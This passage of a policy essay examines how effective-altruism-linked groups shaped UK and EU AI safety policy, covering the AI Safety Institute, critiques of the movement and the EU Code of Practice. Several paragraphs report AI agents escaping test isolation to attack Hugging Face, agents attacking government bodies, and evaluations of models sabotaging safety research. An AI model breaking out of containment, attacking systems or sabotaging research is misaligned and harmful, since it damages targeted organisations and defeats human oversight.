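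Despite the shortage, the government also consulted people with other views. The reviewers of *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the summit, included Christiano and Bengio but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for scepticism about claims of AI catastrophe. By the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce had hired Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI's social harms, as well as Jade Leung from OpenAI. These choices partly answer The Citizens' question about why ministers did not choose researchers "with a different outlook".

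Tech Monitor reported that Hogarth agreed to sell his AI investments to address conflicts of interest. The taskforce said that the department's normal policy covered every appointment, and that the usual rules on later jobs would apply to people who left. Byline Times asked what this meant in practice and again got no reply. Rules that officials apply in private may work well, but they can't reassure outsiders who suspect favouritism.

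The institute also had no power over companies. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said it was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. It could still influence policy by choosing what to test. The paper set out four areas for testing: misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of human control. Harm to society covered bias, privacy and discrimination, so the people linked to EA had not kept present harms off the agenda. Hogarth announced in *AI Safety Institute* (February 2024) that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead that work.

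Former AI company staff took other senior posts. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind as a research director, and Leung became chief technology officer by May 2024, when the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). Someone can have both an AI company career and EA ties, as Christiano does, so it is often impossible to say which mattered more in an appointment.

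### Growth, testing and the missing law

Keir Starmer's government, elected in July 2024, was more interested in what AI could do for the economy and public services. Dunn reports that in November Hassabis told the cabinet AI could bring growth and a faster state. Starmer had also talked privately with Clifford and with Tony Blair, whose institute gets most of its money from the foundation of the American technology entrepreneur Larry Ellison. Simon Case, then head of the civil service, recalled that ministers were finding it hard to govern and saw AI as "the way out of this problem". By April 2026, Sunak had taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic.

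When ministers gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) its current name in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics of effective altruism had feared that present harms would get less attention in this way. But a Labour government made the change more than a year after the disputed appointments, while it was courting AI companies. AISI still does some research on how AI affects people. In April 2026 it published a study of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and in May it announced work with Microsoft on society's resilience to AI.

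AISI has examined whether models would sabotage safety research, and it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. By December 2026, two newer OpenAI models had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. An institute working for OpenAI's benefit would have had good reason to keep such results quiet. However, companies give AISI early access to their models voluntarily and could withdraw it, which limits its independence.

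The campaign group ControlAI has lobbied Parliament more openly. It wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass people and escape their control. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that scores of parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful systems (linked from ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill from the MP Alex Sobel would ban superintelligence and that US lawmakers have proposed something similar. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's ban. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

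ControlAI shares aims with EA-funded groups, but that is not evidence that EA donors fund it. Events were also pushing MPs towards those aims. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over safety and reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in three countries.

Ministers have wavered over whether to legislate on the most advanced AI models, and have not proposed a bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop such models in Britain. Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan had overstated the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a civil lawsuit. On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain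 in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

Burnham gave a stronger warning on 30 November. After a briefing from AISI, the prime minister said that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, put new funding at £500 million for testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham had adopted the risk groups' central fear, but he asked companies to cooperate and did not propose to compel them.

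A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to have models tested independently before release. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Reynolds feared that companies would deny Britain their best models in response. Constantin reported that officials similarly worried that AISI might lose early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Protecting the voluntary testing that safety researchers helped to build has thus become a reason for ministers to resist the compulsory testing that many risk groups want.

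Support for testing AI before release extends well beyond effective altruism. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called days earlier for such testing to become the norm. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set terms for any AI sold in Britain. The EU already sets such terms for its own market, which is much larger and so harder for a company to abandon.

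## Do the groups distract from present harms or serve the large AI companies?

Critics say the risk groups have harmed the debate over what the EU should demand of AI companies, either by drawing attention away from damage that AI already does or by calling for rules so costly that only the largest companies can meet them.

### The distraction argument

The fullest version comes from Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch. They reason roughly as follows:

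1. Longtermists rank problems by multiplying how likely an outcome is by how many people it would affect, including every future generation.
2. By that method even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now, so discrimination and surveillance always lose.
3. The probabilities are experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened, unlike the observed frequencies of coin flips.
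4. People who reason in this way have large sums to spend and access to politicians.
5. Money and political attention therefore move from present harms to imagined ones.

Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and that research on near and distant risks could inform each other. They reject a method that always ranks one kind of risk above the other. As evidence of this method's influence, they cite Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research and its fellowship for congressional staff. Neither example involves a European rule against discrimination, and Loi and colleagues don't name any such rule that failed because lawmakers were worried about extinction.

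The arithmetic also matters less in lobbying than they suggest. A group can work on AI for the sake of future generations and still ask for tests that protect people now, as FLI did when it cited a model's bias against Muslims to argue for duties on model makers.

*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, criticised longtermist method on different grounds. Governments usually discount future effects, partly because those effects may never happen. CEPS said longtermists set the discount rate at zero and fix on the worst case, overlooking goals other than survival and threats such as pandemics, which AI might help to prevent. This is hard to reconcile with AlgorithmWatch's account, in which longtermists do weigh outcomes by probability but rely on guesses. Someone can also value a future life as much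 as a present one and still allow for the chance that a disaster never comes.

CEPS added that longtermists wanted the opposite of concrete rules that apply now, which is wrong about FLI, since it had spent two years drafting such rules. But CEPS also thought that EU regulators had "not been swayed". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had mentioned extinction in a speech in September 2023, and CEPS was relieved that the idea did not appear in the AI Act. On this critic's own account, then, the distraction had not worked in Brussels. (CEPS had a stake of its own, since Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business were paying members, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.)

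Timnit Gebru wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that the movement's ideology was driving AI research and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI gives this charge some support. The charge is weaker against lobbyists in Brussels, because they build no models and, like Gebru, wanted to end exemptions for general-purpose AI.

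AlgorithmWatch later blamed company executives. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasted them with tobacco companies, which had asked for more research into proven harms. AI executives instead made current harms look small beside a possible catastrophe and presented themselves as the only people able to control the technology. Kayser-Bril doubted that they had planned this together and thought they had more likely seen how well the story worked.

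Risk groups helped supply that story. FLI published the March 2023 call for a pause that Elon Musk signed, and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed that May. But when France, Germany and Italy tried to exempt model makers from binding rules that November, they cited European competitiveness, whereas fear of extinction would have been a reason to keep the rules.

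Corporate Europe Observatory criticises Big Tech and makes a narrower claim. It wrote in 2023 that the focus on existential risk "was useful to Big Tech firms too". It argued that this focus gave the firms political access, let them make voluntary promises about the distant future, and distracted from current harms. It did not accuse the risk groups of working for the firms. The same investigation quoted The Future Society on the irresponsibility of companies that warn of dangerous systems while racing to build them.

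In 2025 the watchdog and its German counterpart LobbyControl again quoted risk groups as critics of the industry. FLI's Risto Uuk said the Commission's business-friendly approach was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain was milder, saying the Commission had included civil society but had given model makers direct access.

### How speculative the risks still are

In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch called the future disasters speculative, a description that is now partly out of date. The evaluator METR, formerly ARC Evals, reported that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that by November companies faced lawsuits over loss of control. CEPS had changed its tone too, and its *Europe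 needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026) describes fears of losing control as having worsened with the arrival of AI agents.

A break-in by software that ignored its limits is a present harm, and it weakens the case for treating loss of control as a purely philosophical question. It doesn't show how likely extinction is. That estimate still rests on judgement, and so does any ranking that multiplies it by trillions of future lives. The incidents are reasons for outside testing, incident reports and better security, which a lawmaker could support without accepting longtermism.

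### Who weakened the rules on present harms

If risk groups had displaced action on discrimination and surveillance, there should be some sign of it where the AI Act's protections became weaker. The original proposal automatically classed AI used for purposes such as hiring, policing or migration as high-risk. Parliament's version would have let companies opt out by notifying the authorities that their product posed no significant harm. In closed talks, the Commission then suggested three conditions that companies would apply to themselves. Over a hundred civil society organisations objected, and Parliament's own lawyers criticised the idea, but negotiators accepted it in principle in October 2023.

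Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this loophole to company lobbying. Microsoft, for example, wanted firms to keep their assessments in-house and hand them over only on request. Member states pushed for exemptions for police and national security. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) also traced a later rollback of the Act, in the Digital Omnibus package, to large technology companies.

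The groups may still have drawn attention from present harms indirectly, because negotiators have limited time. The dispute over foundation models took up a good deal of it in the autumn of 2023, when governments were also pressing for police exemptions. But companies and governments had their own reasons to want weaker rules, and would have wanted them even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

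### The Code of Practice

The drafts of the Code of Practice are a better test because they show which risks changed category and when. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, with about 1,000 participants. Their second draft separated systemic risks, which makers of the most advanced models would have to assess and reduce, from additional risks that they could merely consider. Google and Microsoft then told member states, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged among the optional risks, and the third draft put it there in March 2025.

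| Version | Loss of human control | Large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Companies must assess it | Companies must assess it |
| Third draft | Companies must assess it | Optional |
| Final Code | Companies must always assess it | No guaranteed assessment, but companies must look for risks to fundamental rights |

The companies had better access than their critics. Corporate Europe Observatory found that model makers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while other participants submitted questions through an app and reacted with emojis. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. A Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Campaigners also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about consultants who supported the drafting and had business ties to some of the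 companies (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

Two risk groups, Pour Demain and The Future Society, publicly opposed the change by signing CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) alongside Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and a dozen other organisations and individuals. FLI did not sign, but that is poor evidence that it approved. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), led by Uuk, had surveyed 76 experts, including specialists in discrimination and bias.

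The letter answered three defences of the third draft:

- Many companies already used safety frameworks like the draft's, which would make compliance easy. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks cited seriously addressed human rights and child abuse material.
- Harm to rights arises mainly in finished products. The signatories replied that the Act makes model makers responsible for systemic risks whatever duties others have.
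- Systemic risks must come from a model's high-impact capabilities. The signatories called this a misreading, and MEPs who had negotiated the Act agreed with them.

The last defence has some basis, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions high-impact capabilities. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the narrow reading excluded harms to privacy that an international scientific report had recognised.

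The distraction argument is most plausible here. Company safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control, which are also the main concerns of the research field that EA donors helped to build. Once the drafters took those frameworks as a model, the field's ideas could have made discrimination look out of place, even though no risk group had asked them to remove it. The documented request came from Google and Microsoft, which got what they asked for.

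The final Code of July 2025 partly reversed the change. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies must again consider risks to fundamental rights when they list possible systemic risks. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that there are only four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company therefore has to test for loss of control whatever it thinks of the danger, but has more room to conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination.

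The subject of catastrophic risk made the companies uncomfortable too. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the draft also dropped performance indicators. Someone at a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, though much less strongly than it resisted the copyright rules. Safety duties probably threatened the companies less than the copyright rules did, but the companies would have had little reason to resist these duties if they were only a distraction.

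### The argument that safety rules protect large companies

Critics who fear regulatory capture start from the cost of compliance:

1. Testing, documentation and security cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one.
2. Large companies can pay, and they have the staff to influence the details.
3. Strict rules therefore keep out start-ups and open-source developers, who let others download and modify their models.
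4. Risk groups that ask for such rules strengthen the companies they say they fear.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this case in October 2023 in a reply on X to FLI's president, Max Tegmark. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, and said that Tegmark and others were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Meta had a commercial interest because it released its own models for others to build on.

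Cédric O, who was advising Mistral, wrote that the Act's rules for foundation models would be "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European language models, which Mistral was trying to build. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability.

Open-source developers' complaints were more mixed. Hugging Face commented on the Code's third draft in *EU AI Act*, sixteen months before OpenAI's agents attacked the company. It objected to covering risks that lacked an established scientific consensus, and to paperwork for open models without systemic risk. But it also regretted that the draft had weakened general transparency and no longer encouraged large companies to share their evaluations. Hugging Face depends on developers sharing models, so it gains from both openness and light regulation.

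The large companies' conduct is some evidence against the theory that they wanted these rules. In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory described firms that called for regulation in public and fought it in private. Meta called the Code's second draft "regulatory overreach" and refused to sign the final version. Google signed, but wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it worried the Act and the Code would slow AI in Europe.

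The argument could still be right despite that record, since a company can oppose a rule and later benefit because its rivals find compliance harder. The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The leading laboratories largely determine the state of the art, so a newcomer at the frontier has to match their methods with less money.

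The Act's thresholds answer the objection for most small developers. The safety section applies to only a few makers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. In 2023 The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would fall into the strictest tier then under discussion, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Open-source models are also exempt from much of the documentation if they have a free licence and public weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to the provision quoted in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk, so open-source developers lose it when they catch up with the leading companies. They may also find it harder to reduce risks after release, because they can't recall downloaded copies.

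FLI cannot take credit for the thresholds, because it wanted a single set of duties, which would have cost small developers more than the final law does. On this point, the capture argument is stronger against FLI's proposal than against the law the EU adopted.

Exempting everyone would also have helped the large AI companies. Vranken told The Citizens that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha gave Big Tech "a free card" (Narayanan, 2023, *The Big Tech Lobby Watering Down the EU AI Act*).

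Mistral itself later found the rules easier to live with than O had predicted. It committed to signing the Code in July 2025, along with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said that year that Europe's key problem was market fragmentation and low adoption of AI, not regulation, as Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, recount. (Oueslati works for The Future Society, and Nemitz was the Commission director responsible for fundamental rights.)

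### The charge that effective altruism is too close to AI companies

The newest criticism is that the movement will do too little to regulate the companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. The essay appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic went public.

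Effective altruism has personal ties to Anthropic, and the financial ties may grow. Many of the company's early staff came from the movement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Carlsmith left the movement's largest funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude (Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism, predicted that Anthropic's flotation would bring the movement billions of dollars (Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*). The flotation raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, so even small donations by shareholders could exceed what European groups now spend.

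People who fear an AI catastrophe have nevertheless criticised Anthropic. The day before the flotation, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the company's risk-taking, and more than 1,000 people have signed it. The next day, over 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic replied that it was trying to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

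Opposition to Anthropic from the wider safety movement doesn't show that EA-funded groups are equally free to oppose it. The Future Society and Pour Demain joined November's call for tougher EU enforcement, but neither is known to depend on EA donors, and FLI has its own endowment. Williams's criticism is more relevant to CLTR and LISA, because their largest known funder has ties to Anthropic. CLTR advises a government that is deciding whether to make safety tests compulsory, and compulsory tests could delay Anthropic's products.
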